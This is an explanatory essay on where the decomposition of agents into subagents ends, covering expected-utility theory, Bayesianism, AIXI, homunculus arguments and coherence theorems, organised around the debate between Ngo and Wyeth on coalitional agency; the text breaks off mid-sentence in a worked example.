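# Where the Decomposition of Agents Ends: Expected-Utility Maximisers or Heuristics

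## The question and the concepts it needs

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses what to do based on what it believes and wants. People are the usual example, but animals, firms and chess programs often count too. The standard mathematical account gives an agent one set of beliefs and one set of goals. Another tradition treats an agent as more like a group. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which explains a mind as the joint work of many small processes that are not themselves intelligent. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since proposed a view he calls coalitional agency, in which agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent is made up of smaller subagents in the same way, at every level.

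Around spring 2025, Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of ideal agents, commented on Ngo's LessWrong essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) to ask where the division of agents into subagents ends. If agents consist of cooperating subagents, the division continues forever unless there is a base case, a smallest kind of agent that has no subagents. Wyeth took Ngo's base case to be something that can be described as an expected-utility maximiser but looks more like a rough heuristic than a sophisticated planner. Ngo called this a good rephrasing. He added that he would stop at tasks too simple to require new concepts, and was open to calling the units there utility-maximisers "with bounded scope", meaning that their aims cover a narrow domain and a short time. About two months later, Wyeth wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is an incomplete theory of intelligence,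 though he still doubted that coalitional agency was the right replacement.

### Expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser (a maximiser, for short) has one probability distribution, which expresses how likely it takes each state of the world to be, and one utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. To value an option A, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and adds up the products:

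EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A(s))

Here s runs over the states of the world, and A(s) is the outcome of option A in state s. The agent picks the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella on a walk. To put numbers on it, suppose a dry walk without an umbrella has utility 10, a walk with one has utility 6 in any weather, and a soaking has utility 0. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and taking it has 6, so the maximiser leaves it. The maximiser takes it when the chance of rain is above 0.4. At 0.5, for example, leaving it has an expected utility of 5, while taking it still has 6.

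An agent's utilities come from its preferences between gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can find Bangkok's utility by raising the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. A scale from 1 to 5 would work equally well and put Bangkok at 4. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, we can't compare one agent's utilities with another's without further assumptions, which is a problem when adding up the utilities of several subagents.

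Which preferences fit this scheme? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
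- Independence: a preference between two options stays the same when one mixes each of them, at equal odds, with the same third option.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem concerns only the pattern of the agent's preferences, and the agent may or may not calculate expected utilities internally. This is why one can seriously describe a one-second reflex as a maximiser.

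Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with two pairs of lotteries, which the Stanford entry presents in roughly this form, with one ticket drawn at random from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
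| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because it makes $2,400 certain, yet prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 because neither prize is certain and the bigger one seems worth a slightly larger risk. Within each pair, though, the last column is identical. It is the shared third option, so under independence it should make no difference, and without it the two pairs are the same choice. If the utility of $0 is set at zero, preferring Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both preferences. Many people who choose this way see nothing irrational in it, and decision theorists still disagree about what to conclude. Independence matters here because a group of subagents that bargain with one another may violate it too.

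### The Bayesian picture and AIXI

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the probabilities in each lottery are given, but a walker looking at the sky has to supply her own. In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed this case with axioms on preferences that fix a unique probability function as well as a utility function. On the standard reading, the probability function represents what the agent believes and the utility function represents what it wants.

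If one adds a rule for learning, the result is the Bayesian picture, the view that an ideal agent has coherent probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the walker starts with a 0.3 probability of rain and then sees dark clouds, which appear on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Her new probability of rain is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Going without the umbrella is now worth about 3.7 and taking it is worth 6, so she takes it.

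Ngo splits the belief half of this picture into five claims: propositions are either true or false; a reasoner gives each a credence; credences express subjective degrees of belief; at any moment they obey the axioms of probability; and they change with new evidence by Bayes' rule. He rejects the first claim because he thinks that statements can be partly true and that people should reason with whole models of the world rather than with single propositions. His essay doesn't address utility functions, which Wyeth brought into the dispute in a comment. The decomposition of agents poses a problem for the two halves taken together.

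AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is close to the limit of the Bayesian approach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. The prior probability of each environment falls exponentially with its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these probabilities as it makes observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, which serves as its utility. No agent achieves a higher average total reward across all computable environments, weighted by their prior probabilities.

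Nobody can build AIXI, because both it and its prior are incomputable. Working programs can only approximate them, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes. AIXI also treats itself as standing outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. It has one belief distribution, one stream of reward and no subagents. Ngo and Wyeth disagree about whether it is a useful standard for agents that have subagents.

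### Heuristics, subagents and the possible endings

A heuristic is a rule that maps cues to a response without computing the value of the alternatives. An example is "Take the umbrella when the clouds are dark." On most mornings a walker who follows this rule does exactly what the maximiser does, and an observer could watch for weeks without telling them apart. Their behaviour differs when something changes that the rule ignores. If the walker stops minding the rain, so that a soaking has utility 9, the maximiser leaves the umbrella at home under the same dark clouds, while the rule-follower still carries it.

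A subagent is a part of an agent that is itself described as having aims, beliefs or both. The whole is the agent that the subagents make up. A terminal unit is a part that is not decomposed further into agents.

If we divide an agent into parts, and then divide those parts, the division may end in expected-utility maximisers or in heuristics. Maximisers at this level have their own probabilities and utilities, though perhaps only over very little. An example is a subagent concerned only with whether the hand picks up a cup in the next second. Heuristics are rules that respond to cues without ranking anything. In a March 2024 comment in *ricraz's Shortform*, a thread of notes that Ngo keeps under his username, he describes subagents as the product of a "hierarchical composition of heuristics and/or lower-level subagents", which allows the division to end in heuristics.

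The decomposition may instead stop at agents whose parts are mechanisms and not agents themselves. A transistor is such a mechanism, since saying that it wants to switch would not help an engineer predict anything new about it. The distinction between this ending and the heuristic one is partly a matter of definition, because whether a spinal reflex is a simple agent or a mere mechanism depends on how much a thing must do to count as an agent.

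Agency could also fade out gradually, with no last agent. Ngo leans this way too in his comment, where subagents become more "goal-directed" the higher they are in the hierarchy. He quotes an early post on shard theory, which explains values as the combined effect of many learned influences called shards. According to the post, most shards are optimisers only "to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is an optimizer". If that is the right way to describe them, asking for the exact level at which agents stop is like asking for the exact number of hairs that separates the bald from the rest.

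The remaining possibility, which Wyeth thought untenable, is that the division never ends. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give a mathematical model of this in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and prove that one can split any such agent into any number of distinct subagents, each of which is also a probability distribution over outcomes. Endless division is therefore at least consistent. The proof doesn't show that a brain or a trained network contains these subagents, and they note that their decompositions need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

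### Two questions and four combinations

It is tempting to think that the nature of the terminal units decides the nature of the whole, so that an agent built from maximisers must be a maximiser and an agent built from heuristics cannot be one. Neither inference holds. "What are the last units?" and "Is the whole a maximiser?" are separate questions, and for the two kinds of unit in Wyeth's question every pairing of answers has an example:

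| | The whole is a maximiser | The whole is not a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **The units are maximisers** | Partners who share their beliefs and maximise one weighted sum of their utilities | Voters whose majority preferences run in a circle |
| **The units are heuristics** | Circuits that compute expected utilities and act on the result | A buyer who goes by whichever feature stands out |

The voters are an old example from voting theory. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Each may be a perfect maximiser. Yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's majority preferences are intransitive and no utility function can represent them.

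The circuits make the opposite point. A very simple device can work out the umbrella sum and act on the answer. Each switch in it turns inputs into an output by a fixed rule and weighs no alternatives, while the device as a whole maximises expected utility over its two options. (Someone who would rather call a switch mechanism than a heuristic can do so without changing the point.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a buyer who compares cars two at a time by their most striking difference. He prefers B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. If he starts with A, he will trade it for B and then B for C, then pay extra to get A back, ending up with his original car and less money. Decision theorists call such a person a money pump, and use the example to argue that rational preferences must be transitive.

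Ngo and Wyeth nearly agree about the rows of the table. Both can accept terminal units that look like crude heuristics and that one may, for a narrow enough task, describe as maximisers. They disagree about the columns. Wyeth expects selection and training to turn a capable agent's subagents into components that serve one goal, so that the whole behaves like a conventional maximiser. Ngo expects the coalition to remain visible in the agent's behaviour, at least until the agent can plan in the real world about as precisely as a chess engine plans on the board.

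To judge the Bayesian picture of an agent, one has to choose what counts as a part, divide the agent into parts, and stop at some level for a non-arbitrary reason. The next step is to test whether the units at that level are expected-utility maximisers or heuristics, both in theory and in organisms and neural networks. One can then rebuild the agent from units of each kind and judge whether a single probability distribution and a single utility function still describe it.

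## Deciding what counts as a part and where to stop

Philosophers of mind faced the problem of endless division before AI researchers did, in the form of the homunculus, or "little man" in the head. Suppose we explain how a woman sees a tree by saying that her eyes send an image to her brain, where something looks at it. We then have to explain how that something sees, and putting another little man inside it repeats the problem. Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to argue against the idea that every intelligent act follows from an inner act of thinking about how to do it. People can also think well or badly, so an intelligent thought would need another thought before it, and nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

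A theory that agents are made of agents is open to the same complaint. If we explain a woman's choice of tea by saying that her subagents chose tea, we have learned very little about choosing. Some philosophers escaped the homunculus regress by putting a condition on the parts, and that condition also helps us work out where the division can stop.

### The homunculus regress and how it ends

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) stated the regress in its most general form in *Brainstorms*, a collection of his essays from the 1970s. Any psychology that explains complex human behaviour has to posit internal representations, such as ideas, images or maps. But nothing is a representation by itself. Just as a map needs someone who can read it, each representation needs an interpreter that understands it, has beliefs, and has goals to use it for. Such an interpreter is a homunculus. Psychology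 therefore needs homunculi, but explanations that rely on them are either circular or never end, so psychology seems impossible.

Dennett calls this Hume's Problem. David Hume tried to do without an inner reader by treating the self as a bundle of impressions and ideas, in which each idea brings the next one into consciousness by association. Dennett thinks this could not work, because it required ideas that could think for themselves.

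The answer that became standard is to allow homunculi as long as they are stupider than the person they inhabit. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, traces it to the psychologist Fred Attneave, whose "In Defense of Homunculi" appeared in 1961, and to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Dennett. In Dennett's version, which follows the practice of programmers, one divides a whole person, or one of a person's abilities, into subsystems that each have specialised beliefs and desires, and records the division in a flow chart. Each box specifies a job but not how it is done, as if a little man inside did it. One then breaks each box down into another flow chart with smaller and stupider little men.

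Dennett mentions the ability to answer questions about baseball. A program that does this might have one part that works out what the question asks, another that finds the answer in a table of results, and a third that words the reply. The part that searches the table needs only two simpler parts, one that moves down the table row by row and one that compares the team in each row with the team in the question. Comparing two names requires a part that checks whether two letters match. That part only has to output yes or no, so an engineer can replace it with a few switches. Dennett says that one "discharges" the clever homunculi by organising armies of idiots to do their work. The regress ends because each step down leaves less intelligence to explain.

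Decomposition works only if the parts are less capable than the whole. Dennett warns against designs in which a subsystem would have to know more than the system that contains it, since they make the problem worse. He also points out that the raw pattern of light on the retina is useful only to a very sophisticated interpreter, while a message that other parts have already interpreted can serve a much simpler one. The simpler interpreter is less versatile, because it can handle only the messages prepared for it. Low-level homunculi are therefore narrow as well as stupid, and in this they resemble Ngo's terminal units, which also have bounded scope.

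Minsky's *The Society of Mind* has the same structure. His best-known example is a child's ability to build a tower of blocks, which he assigns to an agent called Builder. Builder depends on agents that start the tower, add blocks and finish it. The agent that adds blocks depends on others that find a block, get it and put it in place. Minsky points out that Builder by itself only switches other agents on and off. It seems to know how to build towers only if we count everything below it as part of it. "Builder" can therefore mean a trivial switch or a fairly skilled system, so anyone who asks how intelligent a part is has to say which they mean.

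In the 1980s the philosopher William Lycan developed the idea into a general theory of mind, homuncular functionalism, which compares a person to a large organisation with departments and sub-departments. Lycan denied that there is a single level where purpose ends and mechanism begins. A cell is part of the machinery when we ask how a tissue works, but it has a job and machinery of its own when we ask how the cell works. On this view "mechanism" describes how a level relates to the one above it, so finding mechanism at one level does not prove that we have reached the last agent.

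Elliott Sober thinks philosophers are mistaken about what is wrong with clever homunculi. If surgeons opened a man's head and found a panel of intelligent little men connected to his senses and muscles, the discovery would explain a great deal, including how he avoids walking into walls. Sober compares this to an animal that digests its food with the help of a parasite. The parasite explains why this animal digested this meal, but it doesn't explain what digestion is, because the parasite digests the food too. Similarly, a clever homunculus could explain why someone now sees a page, but not what seeing is.

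Sober's distinction also applies to coalitional agency. A disagreement between a cautious subagent and an ambitious one may explain well why a woman turned down a job, even if both subagents are as clever as she is. But it doesn't explain what agency is unless the subagents can eventually be broken down into parts simpler than agents, or we can define an agent some other way.

Dennett shows that AI offers one way to end the regress, but he warns that there may be others. The flow chart of a working program also doesn't show how a brain divides. Dennett compares programs to orreries, the brass clockwork models of the solar system, whose gears correspond to nothing in the sky. In the AI programs of his time, only the top few levels were meant as psychology, and the millions of basic operations below them were there just to make the program run. Anyone who uses such a model therefore has to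 say which of its divisions are claims about the real system.

### Elementary parts and the purposes of a theory

In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon defined a hierarchic system as a set of interrelated subsystems, each of which is also hierarchic, down to a lowest level of elementary subsystems. He added that in most natural systems the choice of where to stop dividing is "somewhat arbitrary". *Handout for discussion I-501* (Dunivin, 2017), a university course handout, quotes Simon's example from astronomy, where for some purposes a whole star or even a galaxy counts as elementary. An astronomer who studies how galaxies move through a cluster can ignore the parts of each galaxy.

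The divisions above the bottom level are less arbitrary. Simon described two watchmakers who are often interrupted by the telephone. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces and loses only the current one when he is interrupted. The other puts a thousand pieces together in one go, and his unfinished watch falls apart each time. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they have stable intermediate forms, so we should expect to find such forms in nature. An observer who divides the first man's watch into its sub-assemblies is describing something real about it.

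However, Dunivin notes that the parts that lie close together in space may not give the most useful description. Someone looking for the subagents of a brain or a neural network therefore can't assume that each occupies its own region. A stable part also need not be an agent, as a sub-assembly of cogs shows, so we need a further test to tell which parts are agents.

### Tests for a subagent

The writers in this debate use at least five tests, often without separating them:

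| Test | A part counts as a subagent if | Where the division stops |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Attributing beliefs and aims to it helps us predict what it does | At parts whose mechanism is just as easy to follow |
| Error | It can go wrong because it has the wrong information | At simple detectors |
| Consistency | It is a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals | Higher or lower, depending on how much consistency we demand |
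| Situational awareness | It responds strategically to its place in the wider world | Near the top, perhaps at whole worldviews |
| Bargaining | It has its own objective and enough weight to affect a compromise | At parts whose disagreements no longer affect the whole |

The prediction test comes from Dennett's account of belief. In Dennett's account, two people both believe that snow is white if we can attribute that belief to each of them and predict their behaviour from it. Their brains need not be in the same physical state or run the same program. A subsystem can pass this test as easily as a person can. For example, the part of a chess program that scores positions may overvalue knights. A programmer who says that it "thinks" knights are worth more than rooks can predict which bad exchanges the program will make.

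Dennett described the error test in a joint interview with the biologist Michael Levin, *Cognition all the way down* (Challenger, 2023). When Challenger asked them what agency looks like in a cell, Dennett answered that one should try to trick the system into a mistake. Even quite simple mechanisms can make mistakes, unlike a stone, and if one can induce something like a false belief in a system, it must be using information.

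If a flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece regrows whatever it lacks. Levin's group found an electrical pattern across the worm's cells that records how many heads the animal should have and where they belong. They used drugs to change the pattern so that it specified two heads, and nothing visible happened until they cut the worm. The middle piece then grew a head at each end, and it kept producing two-headed worms after further cuts, although nobody had altered its genes. According to Levin, no single cell holds the pattern. The experiment therefore suggests that the aim belongs to the group of cells, since changing information held by the group changed what it built. An error test can show which level an aim belongs to, as well as whether there is an aim.

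Ngo proposed the consistency test in 2025, defining a subagent as a more or less consistent cluster of beliefs and goals inside a larger agent. He treats consistency as a matter of degree, so a person has no single correct number of subagents. A high bar gives small subagents, perhaps just a person's beliefs and desires about one object, while a low bar allows subagents as large as a political ideology. But if "consistent" means obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every cluster that clears the highest bar is an expected-utility maximiser by definition, so we can't use the test to find out whether the terminal units are expected-utility maximisers.

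A year earlier, Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* (2024) had relied on situational awareness. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and have some understanding of their situation, including a sense of self-preservation. Ngo defends this by pointing out that a person's inner conflicts are hard to describe any other way. In AI systems, he finds the assumption plausible for high-level subagents, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, but increasingly less plausible at lower levels. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a page of working notes on agents made up of other agents, reports that Ngo suggested situational awareness in conversation as a fairly sharp dividing line, so that a part without it is not a subagent.

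Ngo's terminal units do not meet that standard. In his reply to Wyeth, he gives recognising shapes in the visual field as an example of a domain simple enough for a terminal unit. A part that does this has no grasp of its place in the wider world and no strategy for protecting its influence. Either it counts as an agent by a weaker test than the one for worldviews, or the division into agents stops far above the level where Ngo puts its base. The first option seems closer to what he means, since he thinks agency increases at higher levels. But he wants his theory to hold at every scale, and under this option "subagent" means less at the bottom than at the top, so what we learn about bargaining between worldviews may not apply to shape recognisers.

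Wyeth looks for subagents in the behaviour of the whole. He accepts that neurons might turn out to have some low-level form of agency, but thinks this wouldn't support coalitional agency if the neurons together implemented a conventional agent. The subagents have to be large enough, relative to the agent directly above them, for us to see them as negotiators with different objectives whose compromise decides what that agent does. Suppose two sisters own a firm, and one wants to expand while the other wants to pay off debts. Their compromise explains the firm's budget. The driver who delivers the parcels also has aims, and is as much an agent as either sister, but he isn't a subagent of the firm in Wyeth's sense if no deal with him affects the budget. This test suits the dispute well because it ties subagents to predictions that we wouldn't get by treating the whole as a single maximiser.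 By the same test, a coalition can lose its subagents just by working smoothly, as Wyeth thinks has happened in the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small animals that behaves like a single animal.

Whether an agent has subagents depends heavily on the test, as one of Wyeth's own examples shows. He argues that not all agents consist of subagents, since it is easy to build a useful agent that has none, and he cites a basic chess engine. The engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, uses a fixed formula to score the resulting positions, and chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. By the prediction test it does have subagents, including the part that overvalues knights, which also passes the error test. By the consistency test it arguably has none, because the program has only one description of the board and one measure of success, and no part has both beliefs and goals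 of its own. It has none by the bargaining test either, since nothing in it negotiates. By the test of situational awareness, even the whole engine would not qualify as a subagent of something larger, because it represents nothing beyond the board. Wyeth's counterexample works against the claim that every agent contains negotiating parties. But Dennett, who listed chess-playing among the abilities that can be divided into homunculi, could accept everything Wyeth says about the program and still find many parts in it.

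### Ngo's stopping rule

Ngo stops decomposing at agents whose domains are so simple that the difficulty of forming new concepts barely limits them. He thinks it limits all higher-level agents. For example, someone who wants to start a business has to work out what counts as a customer, a risk or a competitor in her case, and her idea of success may change along the way. But a part of her visual system that detects edges and corners can keep using the same few categories all her life.

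This stopping point is better motivated than a level chosen for convenience, because it follows from Ngo's reason for having subagents at all. He argues that in hard domains an agent needs several ways of describing the world. For example, a subagent with a clever plan may need another that can't follow the plan in detail but recognises it as the kind that fails. Political factions that unite tend to neglect something that one of them cared about, and Ngo expects the same when an agent merges its descriptions into one. If that is what subagents are for, a part that needs only one fixed set of concepts has no use for them, and the division can end there.

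The rule resembles Simon's treatment of galaxies. Ngo needs to show only that dividing a shape recogniser further adds nothing to a theory about how agents cope with new concepts. The recogniser can still have parts, and some of them, such as a detector for vertical lines, might well pass the error test. A theorist studying how brains save energy could reasonably stop somewhere else.

The rule is hard to apply, partly because the need for new concepts varies over time. A baby may have to learn categories that an adult's visual system takes for granted, so the same part could be a poor candidate for a terminal unit in the first months of life and a good one later. The rule also depends on whether concept formation holds an agent back "strongly", as Ngo puts it, and he doesn't offer a way to measure this.

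The other difficulty is that a unit with a fixed set of concepts can still plan far ahead. A simple chess engine of the kind Wyeth describes never needs a new concept, because its programmer has fixed the rules, the pieces and the scoring formula. By Ngo's rule it could be a terminal unit, yet it plans many moves ahead and is clearly not a rough heuristic. Ngo says that the difference between a heuristic and a planner is poorly defined in very simple domains. This is plausible for his unit that picks up a cup, which acts for about a second, but a domain with simple concepts can still reward a great deal of planning. To get the crude units that he and Wyeth have in mind, Ngo has to require a short task as well as a fixed set of concepts. His phrase "bounded scope" covers both limits, but his reason for stopping supports only the limit on concepts.

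### Agency that fades by degrees

Other writers doubt that agents end at any level. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, urge biologists to understand cells and tissues as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. They complain that biologists readily describe what the parts of a cell do but treat words like "seeking" and "figuring out" as only teaching aids. They think this caution has gone too far, because engineers have had a respectable science of goal-directed machines since the cybernetics of the 1940s. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short digest of their essay, quotes their view that cells have amazing talents but "no insight at all into those talents". In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) reprints, they describe all of us as physical mechanisms made of further physical mechanisms, which natural selection has refined without any designer.

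Levin told Challenger that biologists who call themselves reductionists usually want explanations in terms of biochemistry, and hardly any want to go down to the quantum level. He infers that science doesn't require them to stop at a particular level, and that where they stop is a methodological and philosophical choice. Physicists found the laws of thermodynamics by studying the pressure and temperature of a gas instead of tracking each molecule. Levin expects biologists to benefit in the same way from treating groups of cells as things with goals, for instance when they try to regrow a limb.

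*Notes on Compositional Agency* expresses Levin's view as a simple formula. If we could give every system a score for agency, a system with score x would consist of parts with scores of about x − ε, where ε is small. We could keep dividing the system into parts without ever passing from an agent to a non-agent.

The formula is harder to satisfy than it looks. Dennett's *Brainstorms* mentions the series of organs, tissues, cells, molecules and atoms, which is five steps down from a person. If a person scores 1 and an atom scores 0, the average step is 0.2, so at least one step must take away a fifth or more of the whole range. We could add levels, such as the structures inside a cell, but we would need a great many to make every step small. The scores may not even fall steadily. Wyeth repeats an observation by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that a kidney looks less like an independent agent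 than a cell does, although kidneys consist of cells.

A gradualist can answer that the small steps are in evolutionary history instead. Countless intermediate organisms connect bacteria to humans, each only slightly different from its parents, so it would be very odd if agency had appeared in a single generation. This is a strong argument against a sharp line in the history of life. But it doesn't follow that agency fades smoothly as we take one organism apart, just as a watch's cogs don't each tell the time a little, even if the watch descends from a long line of slightly worse watches.

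Levin's position doesn't depend on the formula, however. He and Dennett also hold that parts can combine into something with larger aims than any of them has, which Schaetzle and Hendlin describe as selves scaling up into a "superagent". Watson (2023), who likewise prefers a modest notion of agency to a strict definition, focuses on how a whole can have more agency than the sum of its parts. If wholes can gain a lot of agency at some levels and very little at others, neighbouring levels can differ greatly even without a sharp line. For practical purposes, we can stop dividing at a large drop in agency without claiming that everything below it has none.

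### Does the division need a base case?

Wyeth objects to endless division and also asks whether defining agents as groups of cooperating agents would distinguish agents from other things, since one could call a lump of material a group of cooperating molecules and each molecule a group of cooperating atoms.

Both points are easier to assess if we write the definition down:

*A thing is an agent if and only if it consists of two or more agents that cooperate.*

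If matter has smallest parts, the definition implies that there are no agents. A smallest part doesn't consist of anything, so it is not an agent. Things that consist only of smallest parts then contain no agents, so they are not agents either, and the same reasoning applies in turn to cells, people and governments.

If matter divides forever, the definition no longer rules agents out, but it doesn't tell us which things are agents. It would be true if nothing were an agent, or if everything were, as long as "cooperate" covers whatever holds a stone together. So Wyeth is right about the definition in this form, and adding a base case repairs it. We might say that a thing is also an agent if it maximises expected utility in some narrow domain, and that nothing else is. We can then work upwards from those units to decide each case.

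If agency comes in degrees, we no longer have to find the smallest agent. But a rule that only compares wholes with their parts is not enough. If the rule is that every whole scores slightly higher than its parts, someone could give a stone 0.9 and its grains 0.89 without breaking the rule. To exclude this, we need a way to score at least some things without first knowing how much agency their parts have.

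Levin's work suggests an independent criterion for agency. His group rearranged the faces of tadpoles so that the eyes and nostrils began in the wrong places. The organs moved along paths they would never normally take, and most of the animals still developed into largely normal frogs. We could score a system by how many starting points and obstacles it can cope with while still reaching the same result. A stone would score close to zero, and we could find this out without deciding whether its grains are agents. Wyeth's argument therefore shows that a theory of agency needs an independent criterion, but not that there must be a smallest agent.

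The division might go on forever, a possibility that the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has defended for matter in general. He argues that there is no evidence for a lowest level of nature, and he prefers a world without one because everything in it, from people to quarks, would be equally real. Callender (2001) replied to Schaffer in *Why Be a Fundamentalist* and found his arguments provocative but unconvincing. Leuenberger (2023) introduces a more recent collection of papers on whether the belief in a fundamental level survives scrutiny and what could replace it.

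Even if Schaffer is right, this doesn't help someone who thinks that agents divide forever. We can measure an electron's charge without knowing whether the electron has parts, so an endless series of smaller particles wouldn't undermine the measurement. But in the homunculus regress, each level was supposed to explain the intelligence of the one above, so an endless series would never complete the explanation. Things can also have parts below the level where agents stop. If quarks turned out to have constituents without end, a quark still couldn't be mistaken about anything and would have no aims that help a physicist predict it. Endless division of agents may be consistent, as the proof by Lee, Kondor and Ngo shows, but in the systems we know it seems to stop after a few levels.

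### Tests that are too loose or too strict

A test for agency can easily be so broad that it makes the question trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that in a very broad sense agency is almost everywhere, because whenever things interact we can say that one acts on another. In this sense, water acts on salt when it dissolves it, and molecules are agents. People would then consist of agents, but so would puddles, and we would learn nothing about how people make decisions. The last units would also be mechanisms rather than maximisers or heuristics, simply because the test counted mechanisms as agents.

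The entry adds that philosophers usually use "agency" much more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions. If every part must meet this standard, and perhaps have situational awareness too, then a person may have no subagents, which makes the person the terminal unit. Someone could then report that the terminal units are or are not maximisers according to what they already believed about people, without examining a person's internal structure.

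A useful test has to lie between these extremes, and where it lies should depend on what we want to explain. If we want to know whether an inner coalition changes what an agent does, we should look for negotiators, as Wyeth does, and accept that there may be few or none. If we want to know what the agent consists of at the lowest level worth calling agency, we should instead use the prediction and error tests, together with Ngo's rule for when to stop. A shape recogniser qualifies under these tests. It can mistake a shadow for an edge, and we can predict some of its errors from what it is looking for, but it never needs a new concept. A water molecule doesn't qualify, because it can't make errors.

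## Testing whether a unit is a maximiser or a heuristic

Watching a unit's behaviour cannot show whether it is a maximiser or a heuristic if the observer is free to choose the utility function. However a unit picks up a cup, for example, the observer can find a utility function that its behaviour maximises. The same is true of any other behaviour, so every unit would count as a maximiser.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

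The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a recipe for such a function in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose we know an agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. Let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent receives 1 at every step, which is the maximum. An agent that acted differently at any step would receive 0 for that step. The policy therefore maximises U, whatever the policy is.

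For the walker who takes an umbrella whenever the clouds are dark, the recipe assigns a utility of 1 to carrying it under dark clouds and 1 to leaving it at home under any other sky. This function doesn't depend on whether she gets wet, so she could come to enjoy a soaking, keep carrying the umbrella, and still count as a perfect maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats Shah's point with a creature that only twitches and so maximises any function that rewards exactly those twitches.

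The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still true and still has content. Shah points out that most of its axioms are about lotteries, whereas his recipe assumes that we see only actions and the histories they lead to, with no probabilities. Without lotteries, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, which we can always supply by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

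Limiting what the utility function may depend on might give us a stricter test. Ngo tried this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), imagining a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If her utility depends on the whole course of events, she has done nothing odd, since she may like round trips. If it depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, such as which city she is in, she has wasted $150.

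The stricter version has its own problems. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand, and no single snapshot of the world could show whether she succeeded. The traveller also never returns to the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip, and caring about that violates no axiom. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and preferred an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later noted that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

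Limiting the utility function does work in a simple enough setting. The Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to a process's final states. If an agent's choices between final states run in a circle, no assignment of values makes them all optimal. Otherwise, we can rank the states by those choices and use each state's rank as its value. An agent can fail this test only because someone decided beforehand what counts as an outcome.

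That decision is fairly easy for a terminal unit. The unit that picks up a cup runs for about a second, and the cup can end up in the hand, on the table or on its side. We don't need to specify the unit's preferences about the distant future. This narrowness makes such units look trivial, but it also means that most of Ngo's counterexamples don't apply to them.

### The cup and the changed payoff

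In his exchange with Wyeth, Ngo gave this unit a utility of 1 for picking up the cup within the next second, 0 for not doing so, and −10 for knocking it over. Let p be the chance that a reach succeeds and q the chance that it knocks the cup over. In the remaining cases nothing happens, so:

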